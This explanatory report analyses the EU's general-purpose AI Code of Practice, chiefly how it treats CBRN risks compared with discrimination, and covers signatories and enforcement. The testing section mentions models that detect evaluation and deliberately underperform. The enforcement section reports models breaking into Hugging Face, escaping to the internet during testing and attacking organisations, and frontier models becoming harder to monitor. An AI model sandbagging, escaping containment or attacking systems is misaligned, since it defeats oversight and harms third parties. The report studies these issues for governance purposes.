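CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that recital 110 explicitly names discrimination and harm to privacy, just as it names CBRN. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which belonged to three of the working groups, complained that the drafters had downgraded fundamental rights to "optional". Civil society organisations made the same complaint about rights and about sexual abuse images in a joint letter to the Commission, *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025). Their complaint about the images was weaker, because these had never been on the main list.

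Seven Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) then wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. The MEPs had all led work on the AI Act for their political groups or for Parliament as a whole, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’*, reported that the minister who had negotiated the Act joined them.

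They accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text that the co-legislators agreed" (quoted by the Italian news agency ANSA, 2025). The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak, who also criticised the draft on social media, wrote that "fundamental rights and democracy are not voluntary" (DutchNews, *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations*, 2025).

Their complaint about democracy concerned the entry on manipulation. Fortune (2025) traced how that entry changed over three drafts. The first treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk, and the second dropped the word "disinformation" but kept election interference. The third defined manipulation as getting people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, and no longer included elections among its examples.

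Researchers at Hugging Face made a different argument in *Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments* (2024). They accepted that the drafters needed measures companies might agree to, and saw the appeal of categories that the largest developers had already chosen for their own safety frameworks. But they thought these categories left out the most likely source of large-scale harm, careless commercial use. Their examples included faulty AI-written code that causes a worldwide computer failure, and systems that wrongly decide who gets unemployment benefits.

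A week later, the second draft listed "established practice", including the work of AI companies, among the drafters' criteria, which confirmed part of this account. But recital 110 separately gave the drafters a good reason to choose CBRN, so this does not prove that they did so to please the companies.

The rights groups and Hugging Face wanted different remedies. CDT Europe wanted discrimination and privacy to have at least the same standing as weapons. In its *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025), Hugging Face suggested keeping only cyber offence compulsory and moving CBRN, manipulation and loss of control to the second group, at least until the next review. It argued that small and open developers could not show that they had dealt with these three risks because scientists had not agreed on how to measure them. Hugging Face hosts the work of many such developers, so it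 has an interest in rules they can meet.

### The drafters' reply and what the final text restored

The drafters mainly answered by repeating their legal argument from March. They said that the AI Act's strictest duties for models concern risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that other laws already deal with discrimination, privacy and online content.

This argument has some merit. A model's ability to help with a pathogen tends to grow with its general ability, but a small, old model can be as biased as the newest one. How much a model discriminates also depends on what people use it for, which its developer may not know.

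But the reply does not fully answer the MEPs. Recital 110 lists bias and discrimination alongside CBRN, and MEPs who had agreed to the recital were now insisting that they had meant to include them. The drafters had also given a good reason for keeping discrimination when they warned in their second draft that companies could build products on a biased model and so transfer its illegal patterns to "many downstream systems". The Act's rules on AI systems mostly bind those companies, which may be unable to correct a model they did not train.

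The critics exaggerated when they called the assessment of rights risks in the third draft "entirely voluntary", because a signatory that could reasonably foresee another systemic risk "shall additionally select" it. The duty was weak in practice, since the company decided what was foreseeable and whether the risk was specific to advanced capabilities. Still, it was firmer than the first draft, which had a longer main list but said only that companies "may" identify further risks.

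Schaake responded publicly in a conciliatory tone, acknowledging the letter's strong wording about the scope of the law and telling Fortune that the drafters looked forward to more discussion before the final version. The chairs responded to the worry about small developers by saying they expected only about five to 15 companies to fall under these rules. Hugging Face doubted that figure because small teams were increasingly building models that matched the best.

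The critics got part of what they wanted in the final text. The drafters removed the phrase "potential consideration". Signatories must now list possible systemic risks from all five types, including risks to fundamental rights, then analyse them and identify which are systemic. The entry on manipulation again mentions harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights. The drafters also added a new source of risk, capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

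Discrimination did not return to the main list. CBRN moved from second place to first, ahead of cyber offence, and the drafters gave no reason. The order of the four risks has no effect under the Code.

### Does the final Code still rank systemic risks?

Torchio and Goodger welcome the final version because, in their reading, it "does not distinguish between systemic risks". They also call the removal of the disputed classification of risks one of the most notable changes.

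Appendix 1.4 still separates four named risks from the rest. Under Measure 2.1, companies must identify other systemic risks through the procedure in the appendix, but the four named risks are included automatically. A company could follow the procedure in good faith, conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, and stop there, but it cannot reach that conclusion about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

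Measure 4.1, on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, also distinguishes the four risks from others. Companies normally set systemic risk tiers, measurable levels defined by what a model can do. They may use other criteria for a risk that tiers do not suit, but only if it is not one of the four. The drafters had introduced a version of this rule in March, after stakeholders told them that tiers might not be appropriate for every harm.

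Discrimination was still on the main list in the second draft and left it only in the third, so Torchio and Goodger are also wrong to write that the second draft made it optional.

They are right that the difference has narrowed. The drafters removed the separate list "for potential consideration", and a company must analyse any systemic risk it identifies and decide whether it is acceptable, even if it is not one of the four. The main remaining difference is that the Code designates CBRN as a systemic risk, while each company decides whether discrimination is one.

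Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to add discrimination to the appendix when it revises the Code, which they expect it to do by 2027 at the latest.

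## What must a company do because CBRN is on the Code's list?

A company that signs the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must assess each of its most advanced models for CBRN risks. It must compare each model with capability tiers defined beforehand, and keep the model off the market if the risk is unacceptable. But the company itself decides where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable. It has to do similar work on large-scale discrimination only if it first concludes that discrimination is a systemic risk of its model.

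Heron, an invented example, is a general-purpose model large enough to count as having systemic risk under the AI Act. It is good at biology and chemistry, and employers are likely to use it to screen job applicants. Its developer has signed the chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

| Step | CBRN | Discrimination, if the company finds it systemic | Discrimination, if it does not |
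|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Automatic | Through a set procedure | Through the same procedure |
| Analysis | Scenarios, tests, modelling, an estimate and monitoring | Same | None |
| Test of acceptability | Measurable capability tiers | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable | None |
| Outside evaluators | Yes, with two exceptions | Same | None |
| Serious incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |

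### Writing the framework

The company must first write a safety framework that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework must set out the company's risk tiers, the safeguards a model needs at each tier, and any process through which governments or other outsiders influence the company's decisions. It must also include a forecast of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far.

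The company has to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about Heron, and at least two weeks before release. If it notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release Heron on 1 June, the deadline is 29 March. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

After the release, the company must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has good reason to think the framework no longer works, for example after a serious incident with a similar model.

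The framework also specifies when the company will run quick, often automated tests while it is still developing a model. The Code does not set the timing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, suggests testing at several points, such as each doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods).

### Finding the risks

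Measure 2.1 automatically puts CBRN on Heron's list of systemic risks. Evidence that Heron has little biological knowledge would not take CBRN off the list, but it may later help show that the risk is low.

For discrimination, the company has to follow the procedure based on the Code's first appendix, taking into account outside research, incidents with similar models and information from the AI Office.

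Discrimination is most likely to fail the condition that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Suppose Heron rejects applicants from some ethnic groups more often than equally qualified applicants from others, but the company's older and smaller models do so just as much. The company could conclude that this bias is not specific to advanced capabilities and is therefore not a systemic risk. The Code would then not require it to set a limit on Heron's bias, though anti-discrimination law would still apply.

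The company might reach the opposite conclusion if Heron, unlike older models, could run an entire recruitment process on its own. Thousands of employers might then hand over their hiring to Heron, and its bias would affect applicants to all of them.

The first outcome is more likely because the list of specified risks barely mentions fundamental rights, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes. So a company that wants to do only what the Code clearly requires has little reason to look hard for a systemic risk of discrimination.

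### Testing the model and estimating the risk

The company analyses every risk on its final list the same way, whether or not the Code names it. Under Measure 2.2, it begins by developing scenarios. A CBRN scenario might involve someone with a science degree but no laboratory experience who asks Heron for help with a known toxic agent. A discrimination scenario might involve a recruitment website that ranks applicants for many employers.

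Measure 3.1 requires the company to gather information that does not depend on Heron, such as published research, records of past incidents and interviews with experts. Measure 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art tests of the model, including open-ended exploration that might reveal unexpected behaviour. For CBRN, the company could use question sets, red-teaming or uplift studies with human participants, and substitute tests where the real subject is classified.

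Heron may refuse to give dangerous information that it has, so testers must be at least as good at getting answers out of it as the attackers in the company's scenarios. If those attackers could retrain the model to stop refusing, the company must test Heron under similar conditions. The company must also reduce the chance that Heron detects that it is being tested and deliberately performs badly.

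The testing team needs relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years of work in the field, access to the version of Heron with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, so a company could defend a shorter period for a simple automated test, but it would have more trouble defending three days for a new study with human participants.

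Under Measure 3.3, the company models how Heron's abilities could lead to actual harm. Even if Heron scores highly on biology questions, an attack still requires someone who wants to carry it out, can obtain the materials and can avoid detection. The company uses its scenarios to work out which of these steps Heron would make easier.

Measure 3.4 requires the company to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The company may give the estimate in numbers or in words, such as "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the impact.

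The estimate will be harder for CBRN than for discrimination. The company can measure how often Heron rejects qualified applicants and multiply that rate by the number of people who apply. For biological attacks it will have to rely much more on expert judgement, and two companies may mean very different things by "unlikely".

Measure 3.5 requires the company to monitor how people use Heron after its release and what effects it has. For example, the company could collect user reports, pay people who find flaws, or analyse usage records in ways that protect privacy. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to Heron, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

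The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It may delay publication longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. This exception is more likely to apply to findings about pathogens than to findings about hiring.

### Setting the tiers

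Measure 4.1 requires the company to define measurable systemic risk tiers for CBRN. The company bases these tiers on what a model can do, and may also consider the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any Heron has reached. Otherwise, a model already in the top tier could become more dangerous without triggering any new response.

The tiers in this table are invented. "Practice tasks" are harmless exercises that require some of the same skills as dangerous work.

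| Invented CBRN tier | What the model can do | How the company measures it | What it must do before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives novices little more help than a search engine | With the model, novices score less than 30% higher on practice tasks than novices with a search engine | Train the model to refuse dangerous requests |
| 2 | Gives novices substantial help with a known threat | Novices score at least 30% higher | Monitor conversations, limit advanced biology to vetted users and protect the model from theft |
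| 3 | Gives specialists substantial help with a new threat | Outside specialists judge that it helps more than an experienced colleague would | Withhold the model until outside tests show that stronger safeguards work |

Suppose novices who use Heron score 22% higher than novices with a search engine. This would put Heron in Tier 1, but the Code also requires a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that people get around. If the company has chosen a margin of ten percentage points, it treats any increase of 20% or more as Tier 2. Heron therefore needs the Tier 2 safeguards but has not reached Tier 3.

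If the company identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it can use capability tiers for that risk too, but they may fit poorly because a more capable model is not necessarily more biased. The company may then use another criterion instead, such as the largest acceptable gap in rejection rates between equally qualified groups. It cannot replace the tiers in this way for CBRN or the other three specified risks.

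The Code requires measurable tiers, which the science does not yet fully support. A study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, found that safety benchmarks were still being developed, including those for the four risks on the Code's list. It proposed combining capability thresholds with safety benchmarks, so that decisions would not depend on capability alone.

Cyberattack risk is also easier to measure than CBRN risk. METR gives an example of a cyberattack tier, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Developers can score these challenges safely by checking whether a program breaks into a test computer. A CBRN tier has to rely on practice tasks instead, and nobody knows exactly how well they predict success in a real attempt.

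### When must outsiders test the model?

Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluators to test Heron for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators must be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management, and they need expertise in the subject, experience of testing models and good information security. The company always has this duty for CBRN, but has it for discrimination only if it has found that discrimination is a systemic risk.

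There are two exceptions. One applies when the company can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then explain the gap to the AI Office and treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter for CBRN because few people are likely to be experts in both weapons and AI testing, and secrecy rules may limit what some of them can do.

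The other exception is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. Suppose the company later develops Heron Mini, a smaller and less capable version. It could use Heron as the "safe reference model" for CBRN risks if three conditions hold:

- The company does not foresee any materially different way for Heron Mini to cause CBRN harm.
- Heron Mini scores no higher than Heron on quick tests of general ability and of CBRN ability, apart from negligible differences or minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
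- The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

The company would then not need outside evaluators to test Heron Mini for CBRN before or after release, but it would still have to do its own assessment. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so Heron Mini could qualify for CBRN but not for cyberattack if the company had trained it mainly to write code. If it qualified for every systemic risk on the list, the company would also not have to update its report to the AI Office every six months.

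This relief saves work on models that are unlikely to add any danger, but it lets companies use a reference model that was never assessed under the Code. A model can qualify because it was on the market before the Code came out, provided the company knows enough about it and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A lack of evidence against a model is much weaker support than a full assessment.

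Heron could lose its status as a safe reference model, for example if researchers found a serious danger in it. The company would then have six months to find another reference for Heron Mini or complete the work it had skipped. Six months is a long time if the danger is biological and Heron Mini shares it, but the company would also have to update its report on Heron Mini within a reasonable time if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer held.

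### Deciding whether to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue to develop, release or use Heron only if it has determined that each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. If the CBRN risk is too high, or looks likely to be soon, the company must take the steps needed to make it acceptable, such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model. The company then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

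The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them and suit the way the company releases the model. For example, monitoring requests and vetting users no longer work if anyone can download Heron. The same CBRN ability could therefore be acceptable in one release and unacceptable in another.

Theft would have a similar effect, so Commitment 6 requires the company to protect the model's weights. It must plan for hostile insiders and for attackers as capable as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company is exempt if Heron is less capable than a model that anyone can already download. Security matters more for CBRN than for discrimination, because a terrorist would gain much more than an employer from stealing a model to avoid its safeguards.

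The company must also decide who inside it is responsible for each part of this process. Under one arrangement that the Code accepts, research or product executives manage the risk, and a senior executive with no role in research or product development, such as a chief risk officer, monitors their work. A board committee oversees them both. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies these roles as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification, so it offers a detailed checklist for them.

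### Reporting to the AI Office

The company explains its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it must give to the AI Office by the time it releases Heron. It can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith, but it must send an interim report that explains why it decided to proceed.

The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must also include all relevant test results, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and any available reports from outside evaluators. For each relevant test, the company adds at least five randomly chosen examples of what testers entered and how Heron responded. The AI Office can ask for more, which makes it harder for a company to show only favourable examples.

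The company can't redact the report unless a national security law requires it to. This exception could matter for CBRN because an American developer might be unable to share some results from testing its model for nuclear risks with a European regulator.

The company must describe how it looked for risks of all five types, including risks to fundamental rights, so discrimination appears in the report even if the company decided it isn't a systemic risk. The AI Office can therefore question how the company searched, but it won't receive the tests, tiers and estimates for discrimination that it gets for CBRN.

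For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, or if it will release a more capable one within a month. It must update the report sooner if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk.

### When something goes wrong

The Code sets deadlines for telling the AI Office about a serious incident. They depend on the kind of harm, and CBRN has no deadline of its own. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

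- **Two days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- **Ten days** for a death
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

If someone used Heron's advice to poison people, the company would have 10 days to report the incident if anyone died and 15 days if the victims were only injured. It would also have 15 days to report a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights that resulted from Heron's screening of applicants, even if the company had never treated discrimination as a systemic risk. After the first report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

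The Code treats a foiled attack as a "near miss", and the deadlines do not apply to it. This is a limitation for CBRN, where attacks are rare and failed attempts may be some of the best evidence of danger. But a near miss can still require the company to reassess its framework and update its report on the model.

### How does OpenAI's framework compare?

OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the framework the Code requires, so the AI Office may have more detail than the public.

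OpenAI does much of what the Code calls for on CBRN. It estimates the probability and severity of the risk, sorts models into three capability tiers and allows for a safety margin. It treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

OpenAI describes its CBRN tiers in words and does not publish the test scores that separate them. It sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, but makes the final decision through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is reasonable while tests are crude, since one misleading score could otherwise decide the result. But it also means outsiders can't use the summary to check whether OpenAI has put a model in the right tier.

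Some of OpenAI's other wording is looser than the Code's:

- OpenAI writes that it "may" seek help from outside experts. The Code requires outside evaluation unless one of the two exceptions applies.
- OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update its report, and may skip an update if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exemption covers only models that have not changed.
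- OpenAI does not forecast when it will reach higher tiers, or list the safeguards for each one. The Code requires both in the full framework, but does not clearly require them in the public summary.

The largest gap concerns harmful manipulation. This is also a specified risk, so the Code requires measurable tiers for it, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has not published any tiers. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than testing before release, which may be true, but the Code makes no exception on those grounds.

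Listing manipulation in the Code was therefore not enough to produce public tiers for it. OpenAI had already worked on biological and chemical thresholds for years, which probably explains much of the difference.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes discrimination among the main risks in its compliance framework. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which biased hiring is unlikely to cause. Anthropic (2026) uses tiers for the Code's four subjects and studies discrimination separately, alongside other effects on society. This resembles the first outcome in the Heron example, where discrimination remains a concern but has no tier that could stop a release.

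### Who decides how much CBRN risk is acceptable?

A company must set measurable CBRN tiers and justify them, but the Code does not specify where the tiers should lie. In its template for developers, METR notes that its own tier definitions "are not prescribed by the Code of Practice" and that developers may adopt others.

This could change the outcome for Heron. Another company might start Tier 2 only when novices score twice as high with the model as with a search engine. Heron's 22% would then be far below Tier 2, even with a generous safety margin, and the company could release the model with only trained refusals. Both companies would have measurable tiers, including one that the model had not reached. The AI Office could question the second company's justification, but it could not show that the company had ignored a number in the Code.

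The Code's final text requires companies to define measurable risk tiers, but the level of risk they accept need not be measurable. A company can measure precisely how much Heron helps novices and still offer only a verbal argument that the resulting chance of an attack is low enough. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) overstates the requirement by paraphrasing Measure 4.1 as a duty to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk".

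CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk and that others may tolerate less. It also found that companies had almost never defined acceptable risk before the Code, so commercial interests could influence each release. For example, Anthropic had promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels", but Stelling and colleagues gave its policy a score of zero on whether it expressed its risk tolerance even partly in numbers.

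CSET also offers the main reply, which is that the company has to set its criteria in advance, so it can't simply raise its tolerance when a profitable model turns out to be dangerous. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* similarly treats it as progress that companies must decide beforehand what risk is acceptable and then document how they applied that decision to each model.

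This is an improvement, but a company can still change its framework. Heron's developer could discover in April that the model had reached Tier 2, redefine the tier in early May and release Heron on 1 June. It would have to record how and why it changed the framework, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The AI Office could then challenge the change, so the protection depends more on the regulator reading the explanation and being willing to object than on the tiers.

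A company might also argue that Heron's risk is acceptable because a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses for this situation. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office emphasised that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

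Companies have a reasonable case for some discretion, as they did at Seoul, because the science is still developing. When Anthropic announced its support for the Code, it welcomed the assessment of catastrophic risks, "particularly" those from CBRN weapons, but argued that rules should let companies adapt because AI changes quickly.

That is a stronger argument against fixing a number permanently than against setting any common minimum. The AI Office could publish a minimum standard for CBRN tiers and revise it as tests improve. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the AI Office may issue guidance to clarify the Code's concepts and will review the Code at least every two years.

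The public can do little to check the companies' choices in the meantime. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises this because it greatly reduces outside scrutiny. Secrecy is easier to justify for the content of a CBRN test than for the level of risk a company accepts, since an attacker would learn very little from knowing that a company had set its limit too high.

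## Who follows the Code of Practice, and how does the EU enforce it?

Most of the leading Western AI developers have signed the Code of Practice, but xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act applies to all of them whether or not they signed. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order them off the market and fine their developers. Its first enforcement work concerned security, copyright and AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. For CBRN risks, it has mainly paid outside specialists to develop tests.

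### Who signed, and who refused?

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page, currently lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters (transparency, copyright, and safety and security). Eight of them had also made the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other 13 are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

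The European Commission's list of signatories has changed over time. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. An earlier version of the list included the company Accexible, which is no longer on it.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies must assess CBRN risks. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and a company without such a model may still sign it.

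xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The Commission gives no reason for xAI's choice. For CBRN, xAI has the same duties under the Code as a company that signed everything.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to ITPro. He complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

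Kaplan's second complaint has some basis, since the Act does not mention capability tiers or 20-day testing periods. But it is a weak objection to listing CBRN, because lawmakers named CBRN in recital 110. Although Meta refused to sign the Code, its own safety framework also covers chemical and biological weapons.

Ten other companies that made the Seoul commitments are missing from the Commission's list: G42, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu and 01.AI. No Chinese developer is on the Commission's list. A company's absence does not necessarily mean it refused to sign, because it may not offer a model in the EU that the Code would cover, and companies can sign at any time.

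Signing the Code probably made the most difference for Cohere and Mistral. Cohere's published framework leaves out weapons, and Mistral had not published a framework by June 2026. Both must now assess CBRN risks for any of their models that have systemic risk.

### What must a company do if it does not sign?

A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does. For a model with systemic risk, these are the duties in Article 55. A non-signatory must also explain to the AI Office how its own measures meet them, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins's *GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code of Practice in Place* (2025).

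Latham & Watkins expect that the AI Office may, for practical reasons, look for standards comparable to the Code's from companies that have not signed it. They add that holding these companies to the Code's exact requirements would undermine the idea that signing is voluntary. Meta could therefore propose a method other than capability tiers for judging CBRN risk, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that the method was adequate.

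Radiological and nuclear risks could be a point of dispute. Meta's framework treats them as an emerging field, whereas signatories to the Code must assess all four CBRN risks. The scarcity of fissile material might justify a low estimate of the risk, but it would not excuse Meta from assessing it.

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that companies that sign the Code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories can still be fined, but the AI Office will consider their commitments when it sets the amount. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

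Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act, whether or not they sign the Code. This delay probably matters little for CBRN risk, since the most capable models are much newer.

### What can the Commission do to enforce the Act?

The Commission acts through its AI Office, which has four main powers over developers of general-purpose models. The last column gives invented examples for CBRN.

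| Article | Power | Possible use for CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Ask for the test results behind a company's CBRN tiers |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and obtain access to it | Have specialists test how much the model helps a novice |
| 93 | Require a company to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Limit advanced biology answers to vetted users |
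| 101 | Impose fines | Penalise a company that released a model without assessing CBRN risks |

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, and it rises with turnover above that, reaching €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

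These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). They apply to a Chinese developer that offers its models there, even if it has never signed the Code.

The power to evaluate models may matter most for CBRN. A company chooses which tests to include in its report to the AI Office and writes its own account of the results. If the AI Office can run different tests, it can find out whether a company has underestimated its model. In the Heron example, it could check whether novices score only 22% higher with the model than with a search engine.

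A company can comply with a recall by switching off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. If a downloadable model turned out to give dangerous help with pathogens, the Commission could fine the company and stop it from distributing the model further, but existing copies would remain in circulation.

### What did the first requests ask?

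The Commission announced the start of enforcement at the end of July in a press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It lists "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents" first among the risks, followed by loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A summary by China's state news agency, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), includes the other four risks but leaves out CBRN.

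The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. This is the most direct source for the date. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests in an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which said they had gone out that week. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, says she confirmed them on 29 August.

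The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and some developers of the "most advanced" models about safety and security. It had left some of these developers out of the safety request because it was already in close contact with them.

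Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Huxiu's second-hand account lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them. Euractiv asked those three companies, as well as Meta and Mistral, whether the Commission had contacted them, but none replied immediately.

The safety questions that Virkkunen described covered four subjects:

- how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
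- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen did not mention CBRN, but all four subjects affect CBRN risk indirectly. Monitoring, for example, could reveal someone seeking help with a weapon. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55. These duties include assessing systemic risks, so some of the unpublished questions may have dealt with CBRN more directly.

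A company that ignores a request may not be fined immediately. The Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it fails to answer that one.

### From requests to investigations

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission responded in October by asking both companies for more information, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

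The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. The incidents fall under loss of control and cyber offence, two of the Code's other specified risks, so any investigation would not concern CBRN.

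The dispute over these incidents could still affect how the Act applies to CBRN risks, because it is unclear how far the Act covers models before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Huxiu explains that many of a developer's duties also apply only once it has put a model on the market. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

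A company could train a model that can help an expert create a new pathogen, then keep the model for internal research instead of releasing it. If the Act does not apply to that model, the Commission may be unable to act on the CBRN risk, even though someone could steal the model. Signatories to the Code agree to assess risks during development, but the Code is a voluntary aid to complying with the Act and cannot extend the Act's scope.

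### Who will test models for CBRN risks?

In May 2025, before the Code was finished, the Commission invited bids for technical support worth €9 million, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). It divided the work into six contracts: one for each of the four risks that would become the Code's specified risks, one for sociotechnical risks, and one for tools to test AI agents. The CBRN contract was worth about €1.8 million.

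In February 2026, the US research non-profit FAR.AI announced that a consortium it leads had won the CBRN contract (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). Its partners are SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI, for expertise on threat modelling; Nemesys Insights, on CBRN threats; and Equistamp, on building tests.

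Over three years, the consortium will hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how an attack might happen, which steps a model could make easier, and what thresholds to use in further tests. It will also test models for dangerous abilities and regularly brief the Commission on new models, safeguards and incidents.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, asks for new tests that remain "private to the Commission". Secrecy helps because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. The Commission can also order red-teaming and uplift studies as needed.

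SecureBio (2026) will adapt existing biological tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and develop others for threats that those tests miss. It will also compare models' results with those of human experts. SecureBio had already won a contract for similar tests from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so American and European officials may judge models with some of the same methods.

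The consortium's thresholds could be the most important result, because they could give the AI Office an independent basis for deciding that a company has set its own CBRN tiers too high. But the thresholds will not bind companies, and the Commission has not promised to publish them.

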